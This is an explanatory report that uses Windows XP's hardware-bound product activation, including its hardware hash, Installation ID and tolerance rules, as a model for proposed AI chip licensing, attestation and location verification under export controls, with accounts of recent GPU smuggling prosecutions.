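# Hardware-bound activation as a model for tying AI compute and model weights to approved hardware

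## What hardware-bound activation is and why it is proposed for AI

Hardware-bound activation is a way of licensing software so that each licence works on only one computer. A program records features of the machine it runs on, the publisher issues a licence that matches those features, and the program later checks the licence against the machine. Microsoft built such a scheme into Windows XP in 2001 and described it in a technical bulletin, which makes XP the best-documented example. Researchers have since proposed similar schemes for the chips that run AI systems and for the AI models themselves.

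Software costs almost nothing to copy, and a copy works as well as the original. Computers are harder to duplicate because each one has to be built, so the issuer (the party that grants licences) ties the software to a particular computer. Microsoft was concerned about "casual copying", where a customer buys one copy of a program and installs it on several computers. According to an estimate in its bulletin, this made up as much as half of all software piracy.

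AI models have the same weakness, because anyone with a usable copy of a model's weights can run it. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model. Developers set them by training, in which a program processes a great deal of data and adjusts the numbers until the results are good. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Large-scale training and inference both depend on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic involved, such as the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia sells. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same contrast as the software publishers did. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, whereas hardware is physical, and a seller can keep it from a particular buyer.

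### The scheme in five steps

Activation schemes differ in detail but share an outline. In a toy example, a computer's only distinguishing feature is its serial number, 40758.

To recognise the machine, the software reads one or more hardware identifiers, which are values that describe components, such as serial numbers or network addresses. It then usually condenses them with a hash, a function that turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. A crude hash would add up the digits and keep the last digit of the total. The serial number 40758 adds up to 24, which gives 4. Nobody can tell from the 4 which serial number it came from, but 40767 also gives 4, and anyone can find such a pair in seconds. A serious hash rules this out in practice. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *hash function*, requires that nobody can feasibly find an input for a chosen output,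 or two inputs with the same output. Windows XP condensed ten pieces of hardware information into an eight-byte summary called the hardware hash.

The software requests a licence by sending the issuer the summary and evidence that the customer bought a copy. In Windows XP, these two parts made up the Installation ID, which the computer sent over the internet or the customer read out over the telephone.

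If the issuer agrees, it returns a licence with a digital signature. The signature scheme uses a private key, which the issuer keeps secret, and a paired public key, which anyone may have. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both work with the number 33. To sign the hash 4, the issuer raises 4 to the seventh power, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.

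**The computer checks the licence locally, without a network connection.** It recalculates its hash and gets 4. It then uses the public key to check the signature, 16, by cubing it to get 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The two results match, so the licence is genuine and belongs to this machine. If somebody copies the whole disk to a computer with the serial number 40759, the hash there is 5 and the licence fails the check. Producing a valid licence for 5 requires the private key. (With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, 7, from the public key, 3 and 33. Real keys are hundreds of digits long to make that calculation impractical.) According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature protects the origin and integrity of a message but does not keep it confidential. Anyone can therefore read a signed licence, but nobody can alter it unnoticed.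 Windows XP repeated its hardware comparison at every login.

People replace disks and buy new computers, so the issuer has to decide how much the hardware can change before it counts as a different machine, and what happens when it does. Windows XP required users to activate again once the hardware was "substantially different". Other schemes issue licences that expire, and the customer has to get a new one.

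Offline licensing, a proposal for accelerators, follows the same outline. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip has a permanent ID number. The operator requests a licence from an issuer, perhaps a regulator, which signs one that names this ID and an amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. A meter on the chip counts the computation it performs. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another licence. Each new licence has a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects lower ones, so an operator cannot reuse an old licence.

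*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likens such operating licences to the product licences that unlock proprietary software. However, Microsoft expected most customers to activate their software only once, whereas an accelerator's licence is designed to expire. Refusing to renew it therefore works almost like an off switch for the issuer.

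### A description and a secret

The toy scheme fails if somebody learns the number 40758 and makes a second computer report it. The hash is 4 again and the signature is still valid, so the licence passes even though the reported hardware description is false. This is the basic limitation of a hardware identifier, because the numbers that describe a machine are as easy to copy as any other data, even if the machine itself is hard to copy.

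In a US indictment reported by Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped servers made by Super Micro to China and moved the serial-number stickers to dummies, which then passed inspection. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, accept that people may be able to forge serial numbers on chips and racks. They suggest using serial numbers for a first screening and then confirming the result by attestation, in which a switched-on chip provides a signed statement about its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded.

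To sign anything, the chip needs its own private key, called the device key, which is stored inside the chip and meant never to leave it. The verifier, the party checking the chip, holds only the matching public key and needs evidence that it belongs to this chip. That evidence is a certificate, which NIST's *certificate* entry describes as a set of data that a trusted party signs to bind a public key to its owner. For an accelerator, the manufacturer might sign the statement "this public key belongs to chip 40758".

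The verifier then sends a nonce, a fresh random challenge such as the number 581. The chip signs it with its device key and returns the signature, which the verifier checks with the public key from the certificate. An eavesdropper who records the exchange gains very little, because the next challenge will be a different number and the old signature will not match it. The recording would become useful if the verifier ever repeated a nonce, which is why NIST warns of replay attacks in its definition of the term. The exchange establishes that whoever answered "possesses and controls the secret", in the words of NIST's *Challenge-Response Protocol* entry, without sending the secret across the network.

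An impostor can copy an identifier but has to steal a device key or gain the use of one. Many people see identifiers on labels, in paperwork and in system reports. A device key should exist only inside the chip, and keeping it there depends on how well the hardware resists its owner's attempts to extract it. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who could read the key and load it onto another chip could defeat a location check by having that chip answer from somewhere else. The signature would be valid, so the verifier could not use it to tell the two chips apart.

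Offline licensing has the same problem because it also relies on an identifier, the ID number in the licence. This number is useful only while the owner cannot change the number that the chip compares with it, so the proposal depends heavily on secure memory.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of hardware binding for AI often conflate three things that require different mechanisms: permission for a chip to operate, permission for a model to run on certain chips, and proof of a chip's location.

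Offline licensing concerns the chip. Without a licence the accelerator does little or nothing, whatever model the operator wants to use.

Binding a model to certain chips restricts the use of its weights rather than the accelerators. The developer encrypts the weights so that they can be decrypted only inside approved hardware, which makes a stolen file useless elsewhere. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes this as a form of digital rights management for AI models. Its example is Nvidia's H100, the first GPU to offer confidential computing, which is hardware isolation meant to hide code and data from the machine's operator while in use.

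Proof of location does not have to restrict how a chip is used. In ping-based location verification, trusted servers at known places send challenges to a chip and time its signed answers. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives one millisecond after the challenge was sent puts the chip that signed it within 150 kilometres of the server. A government could separately decide to attach consequences to the result, such as refusing a licence to any chip that fails the test.

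Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the others. A properly licensed chip can run stolen weights. Weights that run only on approved chips will run on them in any country, unless approval also depends on location. A chip's owner may keep it in the approved location but use it to train a model they promised not to train.

Activation originally locked the copy of Windows and left the computer free to run any other software, so its nearest AI counterpart is the binding of model weights to chips. CNAS, however, compares it with licences for the chips themselves. In offline licensing, the issuer withholds use of the machine rather than the software. Location played only a minor part in Microsoft's system. According to Microsoft's *Learn About Product Activation*, a page about later versions of Windows, the company used a computer's internet address to check where an activation request came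 from, partly because it sold some editions for use only in certain markets.

Microsoft also had the modest goal of deterring casual copying, which a scheme can do well even if determined experts get past it. The AI proposals have to account for smugglers and perhaps states, so the record of Windows activation is better evidence of how such schemes work than of how well they would withstand such adversaries.

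### Why governments and laboratories want such ties

Export controls are the most immediate reason for proposing hardware-bound activation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its control largely ends at the sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export. Enforcement relies on a list of banned buyers, but a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. Location checks, the idea behind the Chip Security Act now before Congress, could reveal a diverted chip, and expiring licences could make that chip less useful.

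O'Gara and colleagues add that governments with reliable information about where chips are might not need to extend controls to more countries. But they caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before rolling back existing controls, and would probably still want other layers of defence.

AI laboratories have their own motive, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of an expensive training run without paying for it. A 2024 playbook from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed 167 security measures for weights. These include decrypting weights only inside a verified, isolated part of the hardware, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*. CNAS expects research on export enforcement to help secure weights too, because much of the threat is the same. In both cases the hardware has to protect its secrets from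 a capable attacker.

The remaining reason is that hardware-bound activation could help verify future agreements. If states or companies agree to limit large training runs, each will want to check that the others comply, and suspicion alone might restart a race. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for checking computing power rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of electricity, governments can restrict access to the chips, and inspectors can measure the work done in operations. There are also relatively few of these chips to track. O’Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

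Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and finds that those most necessary for verifying a treaty are the least mature. Software-based location checks need engineering work but no fundamental research, whereas hardware-enforced licences still need research and development. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and Ansari allows a further four years for sufficiently widespread deployment. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), current hardware has no offline licensing, and it cannot be added later to chips that lack suitable firmware, which means many of today's accelerators will stay outside any such scheme for as long as they keep working.

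## How Windows XP recognised a computer, and why identifiers can be imitated

To tie a software licence to one computer, the issuer must be able to tell that computer from all others. Windows XP did this with a description of ten components, most of which a customer could replace. A Microsoft bulletin from 2001 lists the components and gives the rule for hardware changes. *Inside Windows Product Activation* (2001), a paper by the Berlin start-up Fully Licensed, reconstructs the process from a pre-release build, Release Candidate 1, so some of its details may not apply to the version that Microsoft sold. Microsoft reviewed the paper before publication. Microsoft product manager Mark Croft called it "largely accurate technically" and said that its errors did not affect the conclusions, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Downplays Activation Whitepaper*.

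### From ten components to eight bytes

Windows keeps an identification string for each component, usually text that includes the maker and model. The activation software ran each string through a hash function and kept only a few bits of the result. A bit is a binary digit, so three bits can hold any of eight values and ten bits can hold any of 1,024.

One of Fully Licensed's test computers had a Plextor CD-ROM drive, model PX-32TS. The activation software read the drive's identification string, hashed it, kept seven bits and got 55. A second drive of the same model would also give 55, as would many drives of other models, because seven bits allow very few values. The software reserved zero for a missing component and adjusted the hash so that an installed component never produced it, which leaves a ten-bit field with 1,023 values for installed components.

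Microsoft's example is the processor serial number, which some processors of the time carried. The serial number is 96 bits long, and the software kept six bits of its 128-bit hash. The software sorted the amount of memory into one of seven size bands instead of hashing a string. The test computer had 128 megabytes but was placed in the band for 64 to 127 because Windows reports slightly less memory than the machine contains.

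The table lists Microsoft's field widths and the values Fully Licensed found on its test computer. SCSI and IDE adapters are circuits that connect disks and similar devices.

| Component | What the value describes | Bits | Non-zero values | Test computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network adapter address | One particular adapter | 10 | 1,023 | 165 |
| Disk volume serial number | One particular formatted disk volume | 10 | 1,023 | 453 |
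| Processor serial number | One particular processor | 6 | 63 | 0 (absent) |
| Hard drive | Model | 7 | 127 | 55 |
| Optical drive | Model | 6 (7 in the pre-release build) | 63 (127) | 55 |
| Graphics adapter | Model | 5 | 31 | 21 |
| SCSI adapter | Model | 5 | 31 | 12 |
| IDE adapter | Model | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Processor type | Model | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Memory | Size band | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Docking | Whether the PC can use a docking station | 1 | 1 | 0 |
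| Version | Which version of the method made the hash | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The two documents differ on the size of the optical drive field. Microsoft's bulletin gives it six bits, which brings the total to 63, one short of the 64 bits in eight bytes. Fully Licensed found a seventh bit, which would fill the gap. Either the bulletin contains an error or Microsoft shortened the field before release and left a bit unused. The difference hardly matters in practice. Fully Licensed also thought the last three bits were unused filler because they always held the value 1, but the bulletin describes them as a version number.

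The widths follow a principle in Microsoft's *Hardware ID to prevent software piracy*, a patent that stems from a 2001 application and was written with Office in mind. Components that better distinguish one computer from another get more bits. If shops sold only two kinds of CD-ROM drive, knowing which kind a computer had would do little to identify it, so the drive would need very few bits.

Only three of the ten values identify an individual part: those for the network adapter, the disk volume and the processor serial number. The other seven describe a model or a size, so replacing a broken graphics card with another of the same model does not change the hash. According to the patent, the operating system assigns the volume serial number to the first partition of the disk, so even that value describes how someone set up the disk rather than the disk itself.

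Many computers with Windows XP never had a hardware hash. Microsoft expected manufacturers to activate more than 80% of new PCs in the factory. One method tied Windows to information in the BIOS, the start-up program stored on the motherboard. Windows compared this information with its own record each time it started. Because this check recognised a manufacturer's products rather than a single machine, an owner could replace every part of the computer, including the motherboard, as long as the new motherboard came from the same manufacturer and had the right BIOS. Copies sold under volume licences, mostly to organisations, had no hardware check.

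### The Installation ID

The software joined the eight-byte hardware hash to the nine-byte product ID, which came from the product key the customer typed during installation. The resulting 17 bytes were the Installation ID, which let Microsoft check whether one purchased copy was installed on several computers.

The computer sent the two values over the internet through an encrypted connection. For telephone activation, Windows displayed them as a 50-digit number. Fully Licensed found that nine of those digits were check digits, one at the end of each group. The check-digit calculation counts every second digit twice, so a call-centre agent who swapped two neighbouring digits would usually get an error. The remaining 41 digits are just enough to write 17 bytes as a decimal number.

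The software encrypted the telephone version too. It also put three random digits into the product ID. Encryption spreads a small change through the whole number, so customers who opened the activation window twice saw two completely different Installation IDs. The random digits could only hinder outsiders, although BetaNews credited them with making it impossible to work out a computer's hardware from the ID. Microsoft had to decrypt the number to use it, and would then see the same ten component values every time. The software kept the hardware private from Microsoft by shortening the hashes.

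In 2002 Microsoft strengthened the part of the Installation ID that represents the purchase. In Service Pack 1, an update to Windows XP, it added the product key or a hash of it to the ID, which lengthened the telephone version to 54 digits (Schulman, 2002, *Technical Details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP*). Microsoft could then detect invented keys by checking them against a list of those it had manufactured, but the change did not help it confirm the description of the computer.

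### Why shortened hashes helped privacy and weakened identity

The network address and the volume serial number are the two most distinctive values. Each has 1,023 possibilities, so together they allow 1,023 × 1,023 = 1,046,529 pairs. Microsoft put worldwide PC sales in the previous year at over 100 million. If the pairs were spread evenly across those computers, each pair would belong to 100,000,000 ÷ 1,046,529, or about 96 computers.

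This was good news for customers who worried about being tracked. A Microsoft employee who saw the pair 165 and 453 could not turn it back into a network address, and dozens of other computers would have the same pair. A single field reveals even less. For example, the six bits from the processor serial number divide 100 million PCs into groups of about 1.6 million. Fully Licensed similarly found that nobody can tell from the number 55 whether a computer contains the Plextor optical drive or another with the same value. The paper concluded that activation respected users' privacy, contrary to what many critics had expected in the summer of 2001.

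Microsoft slightly overstates its case, however. The processor field has only 64 possible values, but all ten fields together allow more than 370 quadrillion combinations. Microsoft's statement in the bulletin that 100 million PCs could produce only 64 different hardware hashes is therefore true only of the processor field. The complete hash could be quite distinctive, even though it revealed little about the parts inside the computer, and Microsoft needed it to be fairly distinctive to notice a second computer. Somebody who already had a particular processor serial number in mind could also hash it and rule it out if the six bits differed, so Microsoft is not strictly correct that nobody can determine anything at all about the serial number from those bits. They could not confirm the number, because more than a million other processors would produce the same six bits.

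Different computers can share the same values, which protects customers but makes it harder to tell which computer a hash belongs to. In practice, the values are far from evenly spread because manufacturers build large batches of identical PCs. Suppose a company sold a million PCs of one model, all with the same amount of memory and no processor serial number. Only the network address and the volume serial number could tell them apart. Even if those two values were perfectly random, about 60% of the PCs would share their complete hardware hash with at least one other. With processor serial numbers, this would fall to about 1.5%.

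Microsoft could tolerate such coincidences because it wanted to stop people from sharing Windows discs with friends. Someone who lends a disc to a friend does not have a million computers to search for a match, and the chance that the friend's PC, even one of the same model, matches on both values is slightly less than one in a million. Accidental matches would matter more to a verifier who had to account for every machine in a large population, since two computers with the same hash would look like one computer counted twice.

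Longer hashes make accidental matches less common. A 2004 Microsoft patent application, on file with the Canadian Intellectual Property Office, describes 16-bit component hashes, though this does not show that Microsoft used them in a product. Two 16-bit fields allow about 4.3 billion pairs of values, so most pairs would go unused even among 100 million PCs. Longer hashes also reduce privacy somewhat, because fewer computers share each value and each computer is easier to identify. They do not help if the information being hashed is false.

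### How much change made a different computer

At activation, Windows XP stored the ten component values, and at each login it compared them with the computer's current values. Microsoft says the check was only meant to catch disk cloning, in which somebody copies the entire contents of one computer's disk, including an activated copy of Windows, to another computer. Microsoft allowed some values to change so that users could make ordinary upgrades. The limit was different for "dockable" PCs, mostly laptops, which can plug into a docking station that contains its own hardware.

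| Type of PC | Reactivation if the network adapter is unchanged | Reactivation if the network adapter has changed or never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 or more other changes | 4 or more changes, including the adapter if it changed |
| Dockable | 9 or more other changes | 7 or more changes, including the adapter if it changed |

Windows XP gives the network adapter extra weight because its value is one of the few that are specific to an individual part. An ordinary PC that keeps its adapter can change five of the other nine components without needing a new activation. A dockable PC that keeps its adapter needs a new activation only if all nine of the other values differ.

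In one of Microsoft's examples, a PC has every component on the list except a network adapter. Its owner doubles the memory and replaces the graphics card and the SCSI adapter. Windows does not require reactivation, because these three changes are within the limit of four for a PC without a network adapter.

In a larger upgrade, the owner of a fully equipped PC replaces the motherboard, processor, graphics card and optical drive, doubles the memory and adds a second hard drive. This makes five changes: the processor type, graphics card, optical drive, memory and IDE adapter, which is part of the new motherboard. The second hard drive does not count because Microsoft ignored additions. If the network adapter is a separate card that stays in place, it takes six changes to require reactivation, so Microsoft says that the owner need not reactivate. But if the old processor had a serial number,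 replacing it would normally change that value too and bring the total to six. In that case, Microsoft's answer is right only if one of the six values happens to stay the same.

In the pre-release build, Fully Licensed found a simpler rule that would have been stricter for this customer. It required reactivation after more than three of the ten components changed and gave the network adapter no special weight. The smaller upgrade, with three changes, would have passed, but the larger one would have failed. On dockable PCs, the build ignored the graphics, SCSI and IDE adapters, which a docking station might change, and allowed three changes among the remaining seven components. Microsoft's patent describes much the same rule for ordinary PCs, requiring seven of the ten components to match.

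Microsoft may not have relaxed the rule before release, although the bulletin suggests it did. Livingston's October 2001 InfoWorld column, *Shiver me timbers*, reported that an editor at the German publication tecChannel had found the shipping version still behaving like the release candidate. Both accounts put the limit at four changes for a PC whose network adapter has changed, but the bulletin allows two more for a PC that keeps its adapter. Microsoft was better placed to know its own rule, but the editor was describing observed behaviour, and neither source explains the discrepancy.

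Two details of the comparison made it more lenient. The snapshot stayed fixed, so replacing the graphics card three times in a year counted as one change, because the software compared only the latest card with the original. According to the patent, the software also searched all the parts of a given kind for a match, so it would still find the original disk in a PC that had gained a second one. Some replacements would also have gone undetected by chance. The hash for graphics adapters had only 31 possible values, so about one new model in 31 would have the same value as the old one.

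Replacing the main hard drive could change two of the values Windows checked, the drive model and the volume serial number. On computers with network and graphics circuits built into the motherboard, a single motherboard repair might use up most of the allowed changes. Changes also accumulated, so an owner who replaced one part each year would eventually exceed the limit and need to activate Windows again.

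If an owner may change five parts, then somebody else's computer that differs from the original in five parts will also pass. This is most likely with computers of the same model, which differ only in the few values that belong to individual parts. Microsoft could have caught more copies with a stricter limit, but more honest customers would then have had to telephone to activate. Livingston wrote that the scheme was "deliberately made weak" so that people could make ordinary hardware changes. That was a reasonable choice for a product that millions of people had paid for.

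### The description came from the customer's own computer

Microsoft could have reduced the weaknesses in precision described so far with longer hashes and a stricter rule. A more basic problem is that the description of the hardware came from the PC itself. Microsoft explains on a general page about activation that software on the PC calculated the hardware hash, and that the raw hardware information never reached the company. This protected customers, as Microsoft said, but it also meant that Microsoft had no independent view of the computer and had to assume that the eight bytes it received described a real machine.

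The activation software did not examine the components directly either. According to Fully Licensed, it read the identification strings from the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings. The information passed from the component through driver software and the operating system before it reached the hash function, all on a computer whose owner could install and change software. If any step supplied a false value, the hash would be calculated from that value.

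Spoofing means presenting an identifier that belongs to another device, or to none. It is hard to prevent because a network address must be visible to other machines on the network to be useful, and a volume serial number is written by software. Livingston reported in 2001 that counterfeiters could alter some of the identifiers Windows XP relied on.

Cryptography applied later in the process does not reveal a false description of the computer. Encryption protected the Installation ID from tampering on its way to Microsoft, whether the description it contained was true or false. As in the toy scheme, Microsoft's signature on the reply did not show that the description was true.

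Virtual machines imitate hardware identifiers as part of their normal operation. A virtual machine is a computer that exists in software. A program called a hypervisor runs on a physical computer, the host, and presents virtual components to an operating system running inside the virtual machine. When that operating system requests the hard drive's model or the network adapter's address, the hypervisor supplies a value from the host's configuration, even if the host has no hard drive of that model. Whoever controls the host can define these values.

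This undermines hardware binding, because the licence is tied to the virtual machine's configuration rather than to any piece of equipment. If an administrator copies a virtual machine together with its configuration, both copies can present the same hardware, and an activation program inside either one has no identifier that distinguishes the two. An administrator can also move a virtual machine to a different host, where every physical component is different but the program reads the same ten values as before. Data centres copy and move virtual machines for ordinary reasons such as backups and repairs.

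Checking more components would not solve this, because the hypervisor could define those too. A tighter tolerance would not help either, since an exact imitation has no differences to count. A program can look for signs that it is running in a virtual machine and refuse to continue, but this would turn away legitimate users, and the host also supplies the information that the program would check for those signs.

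Later versions of Windows still relied on descriptions of this kind. Microsoft's *Activation and Resulting Internet Communication in Windows Vista* says that Vista sent partial hashes of components, which it calls non-unique, among other data. For other versions, Microsoft lists the computer's make and model, BIOS details and a hashed volume serial number. Microsoft wrote that all protection technologies would be cracked at some point, and it measured success by whether more customers complied with their licences. These descriptions were probably good enough for that modest aim.

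### Serial numbers and labels on accelerators

An accelerator is easier to identify than a PC. Windows XP had to combine ten vague values because an ordinary PC had no single number Microsoft could rely on. Accelerators have such a number. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's program for reporting on the GPUs in a computer, describes two identifiers as globally unique and immutable. One is a serial number that matches the one printed on the board, and the other is a UUID (universally unique identifier), which appears on no physical label.

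If so, two of the difficulties with the hardware hash disappear. No two accelerators share a number by accident, and the number stays the same when the parts around it change, so there is no need for a tolerance rule. A register could record one number for each accelerator, and that number should last for the life of the hardware, but it could still be imitated.

The word "immutable" describes the hardware's own number, but an inspector sees a copy of it. NVIDIA's guide (2023) lists several places to find the serial numbers of its GPUs: a bar-code sticker, the output of the driver software, and the server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to monitor the machine remotely. A sticker can come off and a printed report can be retyped. The driver and the management controller run on equipment that belongs to the operator, who may be the person under inspection.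 As with the Windows registry, the reported number is only as trustworthy as everything it passed through.

A server has its own serial number, separate from those of the accelerators inside it. An inspector who checks the label on the case has at best identified the case, and somebody may have removed the accelerators and sent them elsewhere.

US prosecutors have described such deceptions in two recent cases. In the first, the Super Micro case, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). The indictment alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. To hide this from the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly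 set out thousands of non-working replicas where the company claimed to keep the real servers. The manufacturer audited a warehouse of these dummies in August 2025.

Some of the dummies were later used to prepare for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded a broker and the defendant Ting-Wei Sun, who has since pleaded guilty, moving the serial-number stickers. The allegations against the other two defendants remain unproven.

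In the second case, the labels disguised real accelerators rather than making fake ones look genuine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) summarises a criminal complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. The complaint alleges that conspirators obtained Nvidia GPUs through buyers who gave false information about the customers, and that workers at several US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones that said "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that did not exist. The shipping papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. The Wire China reported that the new labels covered Nvidia's name and bar codes.

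In the same investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in a scheme that involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs. The Justice Department says they falsified shipping papers. It attributes the relabelling to Gong's workers, but this remains an allegation.

These two deceptions call for different checks. A dummy with a genuine serial number fools an inspector who is checking hardware against a list. Comparing serial numbers more carefully might expose it, for instance if the same number turned up in two places. That would not help with a genuine GPU that goes through customs as a generic part, because an officer looking for Nvidia products would not know to look up its number.

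Both of these cases concern printed labels and paperwork. There is thinner evidence that smugglers have also altered the numbers that software reports. OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China* summarises a December 2024 press report that some buyers of Super Micro servers copied the serial numbers onto other servers, a claim that comes from an unnamed person close to Super Micro. In some cases, smugglers reportedly changed the serial numbers in the servers' operating system. In Business Standard's fuller account, five people involved in smuggling Nvidia chips said they had so far escaped detection in Super Micro's recent inspections. This evidence is weaker than a court record, but it fits what one would expect when an inspector gets the number through the owner's software.

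False descriptions also distort estimates of smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, far less than the sums in the two prosecutions. Kondi counted only chips mentioned explicitly in trade data and other documents, so GPUs shipped as generic computer parts would be left out. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total.

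Inspectors can make imitation harder without any new technology in the chips. They can switch a server on and request the serial numbers of its GPUs, which will immediately expose a replica that doesn't work. They can compare those numbers with the stickers, and with the UUIDs in the manufacturer's records if the manufacturer supplies them. They can also read the numbers with their own equipment, which gives the owner's software less opportunity to interfere. But to rule out a copied number, they still need a signature made with the chip's device key.

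## How a licence is issued and checked, and where the check fails

Once the issuer has a description of the computer, it has to send back a licence, and something on the computer has to check it and act on the result. In Windows XP, the issuer's reply took one of two forms, and many copies never needed a reply.

### Replies by internet and by telephone

The computer sent Microsoft three messages over the internet. The first was 262 bytes long and the second up to 3,000. Both contained the product ID and the hardware hash, and the second also requested a digital certificate. Microsoft's server replied with a certificate signed by the company, which the computer acknowledged in a short final message. According to Microsoft, the reply was about 9 kilobytes long. Most of that was a chain of certificates that let Windows trace the signing key back to one it already trusted.

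A customer who activated by telephone chose a country on the screen, called the number that appeared, and read out the 50-digit Installation ID. The agent read back a 42-digit Confirmation ID, which the customer typed in. Some of its digits were check digits to catch typing errors, and the rest held the activation key.

The 42 decimal digits of the telephone reply can hold at most 139 bits, and the check digits reduce that further. A common type of modern signature takes 512 bits, or 155 digits. Few customers would have typed that many correctly, so Microsoft had to make the reply much shorter. Either reply was enough to activate Windows, so the scheme was only as strong as the weaker one. An accelerator would receive its licence as a file, so its designers can use signatures of any reasonable length.

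After the reply, Windows made its comparison at each login without contacting Microsoft. The computer contacted Microsoft again only if the owner had to reactivate.

### Copies that skipped the hardware hash

Windows XP first made the BIOS check described earlier, which Microsoft called System Locked Pre-installation, and skipped the component comparison if the BIOS matched. If it did not match, perhaps because the owner had fitted another company's motherboard, the customer had 30 days to activate in the ordinary way.

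Manufacturers could instead contact Microsoft from the factory and activate each PC as a customer would, which did produce a hardware hash. Microsoft's 80% estimate for factory activation combines both methods, so the share of PCs with no hash is unknown.

Copies of Windows installed with a volume licence key needed no activation. Microsoft exempted them to suit companies that prepare one disk and copy it to all their PCs. A company with 5,000 PCs would otherwise have had to activate Windows 5,000 times. But only the contract limited the number of installations, and the software could not detect copies beyond that limit or copies installed in somebody's home.

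Both arrangements replaced a description of one machine with a value that many machines shared. This was easier for the largest customers, but Microsoft could no longer count individual machines.

### Three points of failure

Hardware-bound activation depends on the issuer protecting its signing secret, the local code acting correctly on the reply, and exemption holders using their exemptions only as agreed. Each of these can fail separately, with different consequences.

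If outsiders can sign as the issuer, they can license any computer, because the local check works as designed and accepts their signatures. Every copy of the product is affected, since every copy trusts the same key. *Windows XP Activation Algorithm Is Finally Cracked After Two Decades* (Whitwam, 2023) reported that people could produce valid activation replies without Microsoft by 2023, more than twenty years after XP was released. Microsoft had stopped supporting XP in 2014, so it lost little, and Thurrott's *Hackers Fully Crack Windows XP Activation* found it unclear who would still want to use the result. The late date is weak evidence that XP resisted copying until then, because anyone who got past the local check or misused an exemption didn't need a signature.

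The local code matters because a signature has no effect until a program checks it and acts on the result. In XP, that program was on the customer's disk, where the customer could change it. A stronger signature would not have helped, since an altered program can ignore the result. The remedy is to put the check where the owner cannot rewrite it, which is the main reason the accelerator proposals place it in firmware or in the chip.

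An exemption fails when its credential spreads. One leaked volume key could license any number of computers, and the issuer might not notice because exempt copies never contact it. The issuer can give each machine its own credential or make the shared one expire, but either fix brings back some of the inconvenience the exemption was meant to remove.

### Licences for accelerators

In 2024, CNAS sketched a security module for all high-performance data-centre chips. The module would block a chip if its firmware or software was invalid or out of date, or if the chip lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. If somebody found a flaw in old firmware that undermined the licence check, the manufacturer could publish a fix, which owners would have to install to keep using their chips.

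*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a simpler design, intended for manufacturers to add to existing chips through a firmware update. Like the offline licences already described, its licence contains a chip ID, a rising licence number and a signature. The allowance is measured in clock cycles.

When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, a procedure called secure boot. The firmware then looks for a stored licence. If the licence is valid, the firmware records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work until the meter reaches zero.

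Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a large GPU, that lasts just under seven days. The owner loses any remaining allowance when the chip loses power.

The chip must remember which licences it has used, and this is hard to do securely. If the owner can restore the memory to an earlier state, the chip will accept an old licence again. Petrie suggests recording licences in fuses that the chip can blow but never repair, and thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept weekly licences for less than two years. Licences with larger allowances would make the fuses last longer, but the chip would also run for longer after a regulator refused a renewal. Where a chip has no suitable memory, Petrie would have it send the regulator a new nonce with each request.

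O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory traffic, data exchanged with other chips or energy used. Petrie chose clock cycles because every accelerator can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off.

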